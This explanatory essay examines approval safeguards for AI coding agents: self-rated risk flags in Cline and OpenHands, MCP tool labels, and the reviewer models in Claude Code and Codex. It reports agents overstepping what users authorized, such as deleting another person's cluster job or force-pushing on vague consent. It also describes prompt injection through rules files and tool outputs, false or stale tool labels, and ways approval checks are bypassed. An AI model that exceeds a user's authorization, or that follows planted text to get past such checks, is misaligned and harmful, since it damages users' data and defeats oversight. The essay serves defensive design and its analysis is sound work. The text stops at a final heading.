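A fixed list sets the risk flag from the command alone, so the same command always gets the same flag. In Cline, the model sets the flag based on the command and everything it has read in the session. That includes any planted text, which can therefore influence both the command and the flag that is supposed to catch a bad command.

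*Cline Bot AI Coding Agent Code Execution via Prompt Injection* (2025), by the AI security company Mindgard, reports that instructions in a project's rules file could steer Cline into running unsafe commands without approval. According to Cyber Security News, Cline added mitigations in version 3.35.0, including better detection of planted instructions. These make the model harder to steer, but it still controls the approval flag. *Takedown* (2025) examined eight coding agents and found that three supported approval decided by the model, one of them by default. The study judged this kind of approval an unreliable safeguard.

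The flag can also be wrong when nobody is attacking. Suppose a developer asks for old build output to be cleared away, and the model mistakes a folder of original photographs for temporary files. That mistake leads it both to write a command that deletes the folder and to mark the command safe. A fixed rule that sent every deletion to the user would have caught the command.

### What the flag gains over a fixed list

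A fixed list sees only the text of a command, and text is a poor guide to what a command does. One of Cline's own code samples for developers approves shell commands that begin with any of seven prefixes, including "find". That program searches for files, but it can also delete the files it finds. (As printed, the sample would match nothing, because it compares the prefixes with a JSON encoding of the request, which begins with a bracket or a quotation mark.)

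Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, reports in *CVE-2026-30313* (2026) that a flaw in DSAI-Cline made its list of permitted commands completely ineffective. The software blocked several ways of joining one command to another but missed one, so it could mistake a dangerous input for a permitted command.

The model's own risk flag is least reliable when someone has steered the model, and guarding against that is one of the main reasons to have an approval check. When the model is competent and nobody is steering it, the flag may well classify commands better than any list a developer is likely to write. A capable model can recognise a deletion whichever program carries it out, and it can spare the user a prompt by recognising that an unfamiliar command is harmless.

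In *Ignore all previous instructions and give me a recipe for carrot cake*, Cline presents Auto Approve as a way for users to decide when to hand over control. This is a fair defence of the option to run all commands, but a weaker one of the "safe" option, because a user who chooses it has agreed only to safe commands and the model decides which commands are safe.

According to the documentation for Cline's software development kit, developers set a policy for each tool, and any tool they leave out is enabled and auto-approved by default, so the policy fails open. The command-line version has no list of allowed or forbidden shell commands. Cline tells users who want to block a command to write a hook, a small program that runs before each tool call and can cancel it.

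### Risk ratings in OpenHands

OpenHands, an open-source system for building coding agents, also asks the model to rate its own actions. It adds a required field called *security_risk* to tools that can change something, and the model fills it in as it writes the call. The rating can be low, medium, high or unknown. Under the default policy, the user has to confirm actions rated high or unknown, and the rest run. A steered model therefore doesn't have to pass a dangerous command off as harmless, since "medium" is enough. (The documentation is inconsistent here. One page says that the rating needs no extra model call, while another says that a separate model does the analysis.)

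OpenHands acknowledges that the model can be manipulated and offers additional analyzers that don't use a model. They compare the proposed action with known dangerous patterns and take the most severe rating:

final rating = max(model's rating, pattern rating).

If the patterns give "high" and the model gives "low", the result is "high". The model can make the check stricter, but it cannot lower a rating that the patterns have assigned.

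"Unknown" is an exception because, by default, the combined analyzer discards it whenever another analyzer returns a definite level. So if the pattern analyzers cannot assess an action and the model rates it "low", the action runs without a prompt. A stricter option makes any "unknown" trigger confirmation, which is safer when the analyzer includes the model's own ratings. The patterns also miss threats nobody has described yet, and the analyzers scan only part of a very long input.

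Other systems have something other than the agent rate its actions. In Docker's agent software, the runtime, the program that executes the tool calls, labels each call safe, destructive or unknown based on lists of shell commands and on tool labels that may come from the tools' suppliers. OpenHands can also send the conversation and the pending action to an outside rating service.

*Shall We Approve?* (2026) proposes judging a command partly by its observed effects. The system runs the command, records what it did, and gives a separate approver model a report of the effects, along with the task, the history and the command. It keeps the resulting state only if the approver agrees. The approver looks for changes to security controls and for behaviour that the command sets up to run later. An effects report is harder to falsify than a self-rating because the agent does not write it, although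 a delayed effect may not appear in it. The history includes tool output, so planted text can still reach the approver, which is told to treat everything it reads as evidence.

### Keeping permission data out of the agent's reach

A gatekeeper should therefore take permission data only from places the agent cannot write to without approval. Copilot broke this rule by accident. Cline also breaks it, because it is designed to let the agent set the *requires_approval* flag. Unlike the refund amount in the Cedar example, this flag affects only the gatekeeper's decision, so a wrong value doesn't change the action itself.

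The rule can be relaxed for data that can only make the approval check stricter. A model's rating of its own action is useful if it can add an approval prompt but never remove one. Cline could combine its flag with a fixed list of safe commands this way, but users would have to approve every harmless command that isn't on the list.

Configuration files are harder to handle because developers routinely ask agents to edit them, for instance to add a dependency or change how a project builds. Cursor, a code editor built around AI, lets its agent change most project files freely but requires approval for configuration files. It also warns that the agent's changes may run before the user can review them if a project reloads automatically.

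Since June, Claude Code (2026), Anthropic's coding agent, has asked before writing to shell startup files, git configuration and the configuration of common build tools. It asks even when the user has chosen to accept edits automatically, and only the mode that bypasses permissions removes the prompt. These files are sensitive because other programs run what is in them, whether or not they hold approval settings. Much of a software project also gets run this way. For example, an agent that writes a test and then runs the test suite is executing its own code, through a command that Cline lists as commonly safe. A product that asked about every edit to source code would not be useful, so at some point protection has to come from limiting what the running code can reach.

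*Approval Laundering* (2026) describes a failure that guarding permission files would not prevent. A user approves an exact command that records changes in git, the version-control system. Later, the agent runs the same command while doing harmless work, but a hook in the project makes it include an edit that the user never meant to record. Nobody planted anything malicious. The approval failed because it covered only the text of the command, whose effect also depended on another file.

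An agent can also influence permissions that it has no power to write. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the terminal, can offer the user a reusable rule based on the command it wants to run. *From Approval to Abuse* (2026) writes the set of actions that need no prompt as

𝒜(*P*) = 𝒮 ∪ ⋃ ⟦*π*⟧, taken over every rule *π* in *P*,

where 𝒮 is what the sandbox already permits, *P* is the set of approved rules, and ⟦*π*⟧ is every action that rule *π* matches. Only the user can add a rule to *P*, but the agent's action or request shapes the proposal, and text the agent has read can affect how broad it is. VS Code reduces this risk by making one-time approval the default for terminal commands and by letting users limit a saved approval to the exact command or the current session. If they approve a command prefix instead, they also approve later arguments that they have not seen.

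## Risk labels written by the supplier of a tool

Cline and OpenHands let the model rate the risk of its own actions. When an agent uses a tool from another company, that company may supply the rating instead. The company knows best what the tool does, but it also has a reason to make the tool look harmless, because having to approve every call makes a tool tiresome to use.

### Four labels with cautious defaults

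Agents commonly reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. A supplier publishes a server, which is a program that offers tools. The user's application, called the client here, gets a list of tools from the server, gives it to the model and forwards the model's calls. Each tool has a name, a written description and a schema that sets out its arguments. As the maintainers explain on the Model Context Protocol blog, suppliers have also been able to attach four true-or-false labels since March 2025:

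| Label | What "true" means | Value if the supplier omits it |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool does not modify its environment | false |
| destructiveHint | Its changes may destroy something, not only add to it | true |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | false |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside entities, such as websites | true |

A tool without labels therefore counts as risky in all four respects. Under the specification, clients must treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. *Class ToolAnnotations*, a Model Context Protocol reference page, is stricter and tells developers never to base decisions about tool use on an untrusted server's labels. Each client decides which servers to trust, and according to the maintainers, most trust any server the user has installed.

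### From the label to the prompt

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, traced what happens to an MCP call in the source code of 41 open-source applications and software development kits (SDKs). One of them was Codex CLI. Suppose a user connects it to a note-keeping server and asks the agent to tidy up:

1. Codex requests the server's tool list, which includes a tool called *delete_note* and its labels.
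2. The model reads the list and writes a call to *delete_note* with the title of a note.
3. Codex checks the labels. It skips the prompt if they mark the tool as read-only and not destructive, or as non-destructive and closed-world (openWorldHint is false).
4. In all other cases, Codex asks the user, who can approve the call or cancel it.

The user sees a prompt if the supplier labelled *delete_note* as destructive or attached no labels. If the supplier labelled it as read-only, the tool deletes the note without a prompt. VS Code has a simpler rule and prompts before MCP calls unless the tool is marked read-only or the server runs in a sandbox.

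Both clients treat a tool with no risk label as dangerous and require approval to use it, so a label that marks the tool as dangerous has no further effect. Only a label that marks the tool as safe changes the outcome, and if that label is false, a dangerous tool can run without approval. A client therefore cannot safely accept such a label from an unknown supplier.

Most of the software that Yao and colleagues examined does not use the labels. By default, 32 of the 41 products, including all 16 SDKs, have no approval step for ordinary MCP calls. In a live test, the researchers made a note-listing tool return output containing an instruction to delete a second note. They ran five inexpensive models through four SDKs, with a server whose only safeguard was a label on the deletion tool. One model never attempted the deletion. The other four attempted it 180 times, and every attempt succeeded.

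Few suppliers make up for this by adding a confirmation step. Yao and colleagues estimate that 90% of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation. One supplier explains in its documentation that its server skips confirmation "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves".

### Who benefits from a false label

A malicious supplier may gain less from a false label than one would expect. Many servers run on the user's machine with broad privileges, so a malicious one can delete files while handling a weather request. Even if the client asked for approval, the user would see only the weather request and approve it. A prompt is more useful with a remote server because it can show the user what data the call will send.

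An outsider can exploit a supplier's careless labelling. A supplier might label a tool read-only, later add an option that writes, and forget to change the label. If an outsider then plants text that leads the agent to use that option, the client runs the call without giving the user a chance to refuse. This can happen even when the supplier is honest and the client follows its rule.

Even an accurate label can remove a useful approval prompt. MCP contrasts "destructive" with "additive", so a supplier could reasonably label a tool that sends email as non-destructive. Codex would still ask for approval to use that tool if the supplier also labelled it open-world. But Codex does not ask for approval to use a read-only tool that fetches web pages, although the address the tool requests can carry private data to whoever runs the site.

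### How many tools have labels, and how accurate they are

Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random from the official public catalogue and could start 195 of them. Of the 2,766 tools on those servers, 58.8% had no labels. Every server with tools had labelled either all of them or none, which suggests that suppliers decide about labels once per server.

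*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examines the labels of 98,291 tools on remote servers. Of these tools, 26% had no labels, but the share rises to 47.2% without one publisher, which accounted for 45% of the tools and had labelled them all. Only 3.1% of all the tools were labelled as performing a destructive operation.

Large studies of accuracy have compared code with written descriptions, not with the four labels. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python. The study's detector asks a language model whether a description matches the code, then whether it conflicts with the code, and uses a third query to settle disagreements between the two answers. It flagged 1,907 tools, or 9.93%, and 35% of the servers had at least one flagged tool.

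To measure the detector's errors, the researchers checked 200 flagged tools and 200 that had passed. They found 8 false alarms and 5 misses, and reported that the detector catches 97% of inconsistencies. That figure is too high for the full collection, because tools that passed outnumber flagged ones there by about eight to one. Scaling up the misses to match that ratio gives a detection rate of about 83% and suggests that about 13% of the tools with usable descriptions are inconsistent, but both estimates are uncertain because they are based on only five misses.

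Many of these inconsistencies matter little for approval. The most common type, at 35.4%, was a description that promised more than the code could do. Undeclared side effects, at 24.8%, matter more because they include changing stored data and sending data elsewhere.

*Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared project documentation with code for 10,240 servers and found substantial mismatches in about 13%. The documentation for one server described a read-only GitHub integration, but the code included an undocumented function that modifies user information. The documentation for another, which offered access to a brokerage, left out the functions that place and cancel orders. When Shi and colleagues rebuilt this method, it caught only 90 of 197 known inconsistencies, so the method probably misses many mismatches.

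Yao and colleagues come closest to measuring the labels themselves. They considered a case in which every client asked the user for approval before running any tool not labelled read-only or non-destructive. In 5.4% of the pairings of a destructive tool with a client, the tool would still run without approval because its supplier had labelled it as safe. This estimate covers only tools that their software had flagged as possibly destructive. Including the destructive tools it missed raises the share to at least 10.6%.

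Some of those labels may be correct by MCP's definition, since the researchers counted sending messages and moving money as destructive. The stricter rule would also show users many unnecessary prompts. In the applications studied, the share of pairs that trigger a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6% among flagged tools that turned out not to be destructive.

### Tools that change after approval

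A label or description can be accurate when the user approves a tool and wrong a week later. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) describes a malicious case, the rug pull, in which a supplier wins approval for a harmless tool and then alters it. Ordinary development can also make a label wrong. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) gives the example of Desktop Commander, a server whose command tool accepted a command and a time limit. The next version also let the agent choose which shell would interpret the command. Every old call still worked, but a rule written for one shell no longer determined what could run.

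Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight products to see what happens when an approved tool starts to accept more inputs. None of the six whose behaviour they could determine asked for approval again. VS Code identifies a tool by its name, so the approval still applies after the change. Vercel's AI SDK can report a changed definition, but only if the developer turns the check on. An older version of the scanner mcp-scan compared fingerprints of only the tool's description, so it missed changes to the inputs.

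A client could detect every change to a definition by pinning it, which means storing a fingerprint of the approved version and asking again when the fingerprint no longer matches. Ameur and colleagues counted how many prompts this would have caused over 21 months of releases from 39 servers, and compared it with other rules:

| When the client asks again about an existing tool | Prompts | Compatible changes that allow new inputs, accepted silently |
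|---|---|---|
| Anything in the definition changes | 2,004 | 0 |
| The input schema changes | 1,197 | 0 |
| The new schema may allow inputs the old one did not (SchemaCaps) | 645 | 0 |
| Old calls might stop working | 617 | 412 |

SchemaCaps also prompts for approval again if a label becomes riskier, for example when a tool loses its read-only label. This helps only if the supplier updates the label. The rule ignores changes to descriptions, although the model reads them and a supplier could plant instructions there. None of the rules in the table detects when a tool's behaviour changes but its definition stays the same. Ameur and colleagues also concede that 645 prompts are enough to encourage people to approve without reading.

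Clients cannot use the official catalogue to check whether a tool's label has changed. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) examined all 72,606 of the catalogue's version records and found that none contained tool definitions. The catalogue does record server addresses, and 370 of the 8,900 servers with more than one version had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan believes that most of these moves were routine migrations, but a takeover would look the same in the catalogue. He recommends that the catalogue keep a history of tool definitions and that a change of host require the user's consent.

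Clients may also notice changes late. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) notes on the July revision, a client may reuse a saved tool list for as long as the server permits. The supplier can therefore influence how soon the client rechecks the labels.

### The dispute over what labels can do

According to the maintainers' post, this argument began when the labels were first proposed. Justin Spahr-Summers, a co-creator of MCP, asked how a client could use a label it could not trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore labels from untrusted servers. The compromise was to call every label a hint and let the client decide how much weight to give it.

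The maintainers' argument for the labels assumes that suppliers are honest. If a client skips the prompt for read-only tools from a supplier it trusts, the remaining prompts are more likely to concern calls worth reading. A company that runs its own servers can also use their labels in a policy engine, for example to block open-world tools in any session that has read private data. The maintainers accept that a server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files, and they advise developers to rely on sandboxes or network controls for guarantees.

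Critics object that developers read too much into the labels. In *MCP annotations are a UX layer, not a security layer*, gyorgy writes that many developers mistook them for a permission system like the one that protects files, when a label is only text that the server's author typed. Adding more labels would not solve this, because a supplier that lies about readOnlyHint can also lie in any new field.

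The two sides largely agree about what a label can prove. The maintainers' argument holds when a client has another reason to trust the supplier, as a company does with its own servers. The argument is much weaker for a client that trusts every installed server, which the maintainers say most clients do.

### Labels for data

A tool's risk also depends on what else the agent can do. Searching a mailbox is harmless until the agent can also send messages to strangers. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of three things: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Labels on individual tools don't show whether a session has already combined all three.

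GitHub and OpenAI staff have therefore proposed labels for the data that tools return. Their proposal, SEP-1913, was still a draft in April 2026, according to the Model Context Protocol group that reviews such ideas. A March version of the Model Context Protocol (2026) post describes how the labels would accumulate. If each result arrives with a sensitivity level, the session's level is

new level = max(old level, level of the latest result).

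Yes-or-no labels work the same way, so one "untrusted" result marks the whole session. If an agent reads a salary file and then a web page, the session contains both private data and untrusted content, and the client can require approval before sending anything out. The labels stay in place once set, so a long session may end up requiring approval for every outgoing message.

The server still writes these labels. Because the overall risk level is the maximum of all the labels, a server cannot lower a level that another server's data has raised, and a false label can only hide the risk of its own data. An attack can still succeed if the server returns planted text and marks it as trusted. A cautious client would treat all results from open-world tools as untrusted, whatever their labels.

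The March post also covers an *egressHint* for tools that can send data out and a *reversibleHint* for changes the user can undo. The *egressHint* would reveal the risk in the web-page example. The review group is considering labels that vary from call to call, which would suit a tool that reads or writes depending on its arguments.

### Verification by a registry or gateway

In *tool annotations are becoming the risk vocabulary for agentic systems*, the software company Stacklok suggests that a curated registry inspect source code to check that the labels are accurate. Clients could then rely on the registry's judgement instead of the supplier's word. *ETDI* proposes signing the tool definition, but a signature would not show that the labels are accurate, just as signing a token does not show that the claims in it are true.

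Such inspection needs better tools than the usual security scanners. Agent Scan, the successor to mcp-scan, raised a serious alert for 50 of the 197 known inconsistencies, while the detector that Shi and colleagues built to find them caught 192. Inspection also works best for software that users install themselves, because a remote supplier can show the registry one program and run another. By August 2026, about half the servers in Afsar's census were available only remotely.

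A registry can also test what a server does when it runs. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) starts servers in isolation and compares the network access that their tools declare with the traffic it observes. This catches only behaviour that the test triggers, and a later release can change the result. Rechecking the servers that have changed most is not enough. Bharti, in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), found that re-auditing the 5% of servers with the most past changes would catch only about 10% of those whose descriptions changed next.

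A gateway between the client and the server could enforce some labels instead of verifying them. It could block network access for a local tool labelled closed-world, and give a tool labelled read-only a password or key that permits only reading. A falsely labelled tool would then usually fail instead of doing damage. If the server is remote, the gateway can limit what data and credentials the supplier receives, but it cannot control what the supplier does with them.

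## Two reviewer models that read different parts of the record

A supplier writes a tool's labels in advance, without knowing what an agent will use the tool for. A reviewer model judges each call as the agent makes it, and can compare the call with what the user asked for. In spring 2026, the coding agents Claude Code and Codex began to offer such a reviewer in place of the person who clicks approve. Anthropic calls the Claude Code version auto mode, and OpenAI calls the Codex version Auto-review.

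From the session record, auto mode's reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Auto-review's reviewer also reads the outputs of those calls and the progress updates that the agent shows the user. This difference affects who can influence each reviewer and which facts it can check.

### Which actions reach a reviewer

Neither reviewer checks every action. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* set out three tiers:

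1. Tools that cannot change anything, such as those that read or search files, run at once. So does any action that matches one of the user's own "always allow" rules.
2. Edits to files inside the project run without review, because the user can inspect them through version control.
3. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and file operations elsewhere on the machine.

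The user's rules are a weak point in the first tier. Many users, for instance, have allowed every command that starts a Python interpreter, and such a command can do almost anything. Claude Code suspends rules this broad while auto mode is on and keeps narrow ones, such as a rule for running the project's tests. Anthropic warns that even a narrow rule can let through a destructive argument the user did not foresee. A stricter setting suspends all the user's allow rules for shell commands, so more commands wait for the reviewer.

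The second tier now has exceptions. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, writes to certain protected paths go to the reviewer even if a rule allows them. These paths include Claude Code's own configuration, the kind of file that Copilot's agent could once edit without approval.

Codex uses a sandbox to decide which actions need review. The sandbox limits where the agent can write and whether it can use the network, and the reviewer runs only when the agent asks to go beyond those limits (OpenAI, *Auto-review*). *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer.

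Calls to outside tools go to Auto-review only if the tool's labels or the user's configuration require approval, so a supplier's false label can keep a call from reaching the reviewer. Auto mode's third tier has no such condition. Broad rules are a problem for Codex too. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users had allowed every command beginning with "python". OpenAI advises users to write narrower rules because a broad one often removes the boundary that Auto-review is meant to guard.

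### How each reviewer reaches a decision

Auto mode's reviewer, which Anthropic calls a classifier, can examine an action twice. On the first pass, it gives a one-word answer under an instruction to err toward blocking. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the same model gets the same input again with an instruction to reason carefully before deciding. Claude Code blocks the action only if both passes flag it. The first pass uses little compute, and the second removes most of the first pass's false alarms.

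On both passes, the reviewer follows fixed instructions. It must judge what an action would do, whatever the command looks like, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer must judge the script. The reviewer then checks the action against more than twenty rules for blocking, looks for exceptions, and considers what the user authorized. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorized. A request to "clean up my branches" does not permit a mass deletion, and the reviewer must treat "can we fix this?" as a question rather than an order.

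A later version lets the user's intent override some rules but not others. The rule against sending code or secrets to an outside destination is absolute, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Auto-review depends more on authorization. It can approve even a high-risk action if the user has authorized it clearly enough, although the policy may block some actions even with the user's approval (OpenAI, 2026).

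OpenAI's reviewer is itself a Codex agent with a narrower job. It can run read-only checks to fill in missing context, though it rarely does. Its instructions tell it to treat the conversation and the tool results as evidence, to ignore any commands inside them, and to become more cautious when part of the record is missing.

After a refusal, both products tell the agent to find a safer way to do the task and not to work around the block. They also limit repeated attempts. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three in a row, or ten within the last fifty reviews in that turn. Without a limit, even a good reviewer would eventually make a mistake. If a reviewer missed 17% of dangerous actions and each attempt were independent, an agent would get at least one of three attempts through with probability

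1 − 0.83³ ≈ 0.43.

Repeated attempts at the same action are not independent, so the real figure could be much lower. But if an agent rewords its command each time, its attempts are closer to independent.

### What each reviewer cannot check

| Part of the record | Auto mode's reviewer | Auto-review's reviewer | Who can affect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Yes | Yes | The user, and anyone whose text the user pastes in |
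| Tool calls | Yes, apart from read-only lookups | The relevant ones | The agent |
| Tool outputs | No | The relevant ones | Authors of web pages and files, tool suppliers, other users of shared systems |
| Agent's visible messages | No | Yes | The agent |
| Agent's hidden reasoning | No | No | The agent |

One incident from Anthropic's internal log shows why the missing outputs matter. A user said "cancel my job". The agent listed the jobs on a shared computing cluster, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it, although nobody had checked whose job it was.

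Suppose the agent makes a call to delete job abc123. Auto mode's reviewer gets the user's request and the call, but not the list of jobs the cluster returned, so it cannot check whether the agent found the ID in that list or made it up. Anthropic accepts this loss in exchange for protection against planted text. The reviewer should block the deletion because the user never named that job, but it would have the same reason to block it if abc123 were the user's only job.

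Auto-review's reviewer can read the list. If the list gives an owner for each job, the reviewer can let the agent delete the user's job but not a colleague's. But the list also contains job names that other people chose, so those people can write text that the reviewer will read. They can also do this through web pages, documents and error messages. An instruction to treat all of this text as evidence helps only to the extent that the model follows it.

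Anthropic argues that its reviewer rarely needs the outputs. If a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to an outside address, the reviewer never reads the file, but it sees the agent's call to send them somewhere the user never mentioned, which is enough to block the call. The argument is strong for actions that look harmful in themselves, but weaker when the harm depends on a fact that appears only in an output, such as whether a folder contains temporary files or someone's only copy of their data.

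Claude Code now fails closed in one such case. From version 2.1.205, its reviewer blocks the forced deletion of a whole folder if the command names the folder only through a variable whose value came from earlier output. The agent can try again with the path written out. The reviewer can then check which folder the command would delete, but still not where the agent got the path.

Anthropic leaves out the agent's messages for a different reason. An agent trying to finish a task may write that the user "implicitly approved" a step, or that a target is definitely its own, and a reviewer that reads this may accept it. Leaving the messages out removes that influence, but it also removes the questions that the user was answering. If the agent asks whether to delete the old branches on the server as well, and the user types "yes", the reviewer gets the "yes" without the question, whereas Auto-review's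 reviewer would get both.

Anthropic tested several combinations and chose to show the reviewer the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Adding the agent's messages and the tool outputs made the reviewer worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request, perhaps because a longer record gives the agent's account more influence. The reviewer missed the least when it saw only the tool calls, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

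Planted text can still affect auto mode indirectly, because the agent reads the tool outputs and then writes the calls that the reviewer checks. A separate detector therefore scans each output before the agent reads it and adds a warning if the text looks like an attempt to take control of the agent. To succeed, an attack has to get past this detector, steer the agent, and produce a call that the reviewer classifies as safe and in line with the user's wishes.

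Current versions of auto mode also give the reviewer the contents of CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions that the agent reads too. Anthropic suggests using it for conventions such as "never force push", which make the reviewer stricter. But the file is free text, so a sentence in it could just as easily make an action sound approved. Auto mode ignores its own configuration block in a project's settings files because a downloaded repository could otherwise add exceptions to the rules, yet such a repository can also contain a CLAUDE.md.

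### Checks when one agent hands work to another

Claude Code's main agent can hand part of a job to a sub-agent, which has its own conversation where the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message. A reviewer that saw only this conversation would therefore treat any delegated task as something the user had ordered. For example, if a user asks for a tidy-up and the main agent tells a sub-agent to delete every old branch on the server, the reviewer would see an explicit order to delete the branches and assume it came from the user.

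Auto mode deals with this at three points:

1. Before the sub-agent starts, the reviewer examines the task in the main conversation, where it can still compare it with the user's request. It can refuse the handoff.
2. While the sub-agent works, the reviewer checks its actions under the same rules as the main agent's.
3. When the sub-agent finishes, the reviewer goes through its full history of actions, in case planted text steered it partway through. If something looks wrong, Claude Code puts a warning in front of the results and still passes them on.

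The last check comes too late to undo anything the sub-agent has done, but it can make the main agent more careful with the results.

Anthropic's accounts of the first check differ. The March post describes it as part of the system, but according to later documentation, only versions 2.1.178 and later examine the task before a sub-agent starts. If the documentation is right, a sub-agent in an earlier version could begin a task the user never requested, and its own record would show the task as authorized. Since version 2.1.222, the reviewer has also checked messages that Claude sends to other agents.

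### Auto mode's results in March 2026

Anthropic tested auto mode on three sets of actions. The first contained ordinary traffic from its own employees. The second contained real "overeager" actions, in which the agent tried to help but did more than the user had authorized. The third contained artificial attempts to send data to outside destinations, many of them disguised.

| Test set | What the percentage measures | First pass alone | Both passes |
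|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second pass makes auto mode far less annoying and somewhat less safe. Let *m*₁ be the share of dangerous actions that the first pass misses, and *m*₂ the share of the remaining ones that the second pass lets go. The total share missed is

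*m* = *m*₁ + (1 − *m*₁)*m*₂.

For the overeager actions, *m*₁ is 0.066 and *m* is 0.17, so *m*₂ is about 0.11, meaning the second pass let through roughly one in nine of the dangerous actions the first pass had caught. These account for about 60% of all misses. On ordinary traffic, the second pass cleared about 95% of the first pass's false alarms.

Anthropic examined the overeager actions that the reviewer had missed. In most of them, the reviewer had recognised the danger, seeing that a command would delete something or overwrite the history of a shared branch, but it had accepted weak evidence that the user had agreed. In one example, the user had said "Clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes), and the reviewer took this as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite earlier work. In another, it treated the approval of one action as approval of a similar one.

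In these cases the user had said the words and no one had falsified a signal, but the words didn't cover the action, much as a supervisor's approval of one refund doesn't cover the next. Careful reasoning may make this error more likely, because it gives the model more chances to find something that resembles consent. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by rewording the instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

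The 17% figure corresponds to about nine misses out of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 52 actions also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the set excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise run the agent without checks, and "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully.

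The reviewer in these tests was Claude Sonnet 4.6. Auto mode now uses Sonnet 5 by default, and its rules have grown considerably, so the March percentages do not apply to the current product.

### Auto-review's results in April 2026

Trębacz and colleagues measured how often Auto-review agreed with users. It approved 99.1% of the requests to leave the sandbox that OpenAI's staff had approved in March. The effective approval rate across all actions was 99.93%, but this includes the many actions inside the sandbox that Auto-review never checked. In the example of 10,000 actions, it refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative for four of those and stopped to ask the user about the other three, so the user was interrupted three times instead of 720.

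These figures show that Auto-review seldom hinders work. They provide little evidence that it is safe, because the benchmark is what users approved, and OpenAI lists users approving commands they don't understand as one of the problems Auto-review should solve.

To test safety, OpenAI used mostly artificial cases and measured recall, the share of dangerous cases that the reviewer denies. Recall was 90.3% for overeager actions, which included unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations, and 99.3% for prompt injection. A footnote limits the second figure to three categories of attack: remote code execution, theft of secrets and uploads to outside destinations. When all categories are included, among them destructive deletions and data tampering, recall for prompt injection falls to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues attribute most of the additional misses to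 cases that the reviewer considered not serious enough to block, a judgement the researchers often shared. Their explanation may well be right, but it means the lower figure partly measures disagreement about what counts as dangerous.

Auto-review also scored 96.1% on the hard version of MonitoringBench, a benchmark for models that monitor coding agents. A session counts as caught if the reviewer would reject any action in it, even if the rejection comes after the damage or targets an action other than the harmful one.

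Auto-review's 90.3% recall on overeager actions is not directly comparable with auto mode's 83%, because OpenAI used synthetic cases, Anthropic used real ones, and each company chose its own. OpenAI's tests used GPT-5.4 Thinking with little reasoning as the reviewer, and Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at both spotting risk and working out what the user wanted.

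### Repository visibility and git status

When auto mode launched, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned that the reviewer might allow a risky action if it had too little information about the user's environment. For example, pushing code to a team's private repository is ordinary work, but pushing it to a public one may publish trade secrets. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes two additions that help the reviewer tell such cases apart. The reviewer now takes into account whether the destination of a push is public, private or trusted, and it is given information about whether the project has unsaved work before a command that might discard that work.

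The second addition is the more reliable of the two. Before a command that would discard uncommitted changes, Claude Code itself runs *git status*, which lists files that differ from the last saved version, and reports whether any work is at risk. The agent doesn't write this report, and the obvious way for it to change the contents is to save the work first, which also removes the danger. A repository's configuration can make git leave new files out of the list, so Claude Code requests them regardless of that setting. A normal status report still omits files that a project's settings exclude from git, even if no other copy exists.

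Repository visibility is harder to establish. The hosting service records it, and whoever administers the repository can change it there. But the reviewer does not see tool outputs, including the output of a command that looks up the setting. According to Anthropic, the reviewer assumes that a repository is private unless its host and name suggest otherwise or the conversation contains evidence the reviewer can read, such as a message in which the user calls it public. Its judgment therefore depends on the person who named the repository and on what the user mentions. If an administrator makes a private repository public during the session, the reviewer may keep treating it as private.

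The default assumption also errs toward allowing too much, because confidential material is allowed in a private repository. Anthropic limits the damage by applying stricter rules to secrets and personal data, under which a private destination alone is not enough to make pushing either acceptable.

Auto mode treats a project's remotes, which are the addresses of its copies on other servers, as trusted destinations. Before version 2.1.200, these included remotes the agent had added during the session, so the agent could extend the list its own approval depended on. Auto mode now trusts only remotes that existed when the session began. It also blocks the agent from changing where pushes go unless the user has named the new destination.

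Developers can give the reviewer more context through a hook that attaches a note to a tool's result. The note can restore a specific fact, such as who owns a job, without passing on the whole output. This approach is safe only if the hook extracts only that fact, since a hook that copied a web page into its note would again let the page's author put text in front of the reviewer.

### Tests by Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs

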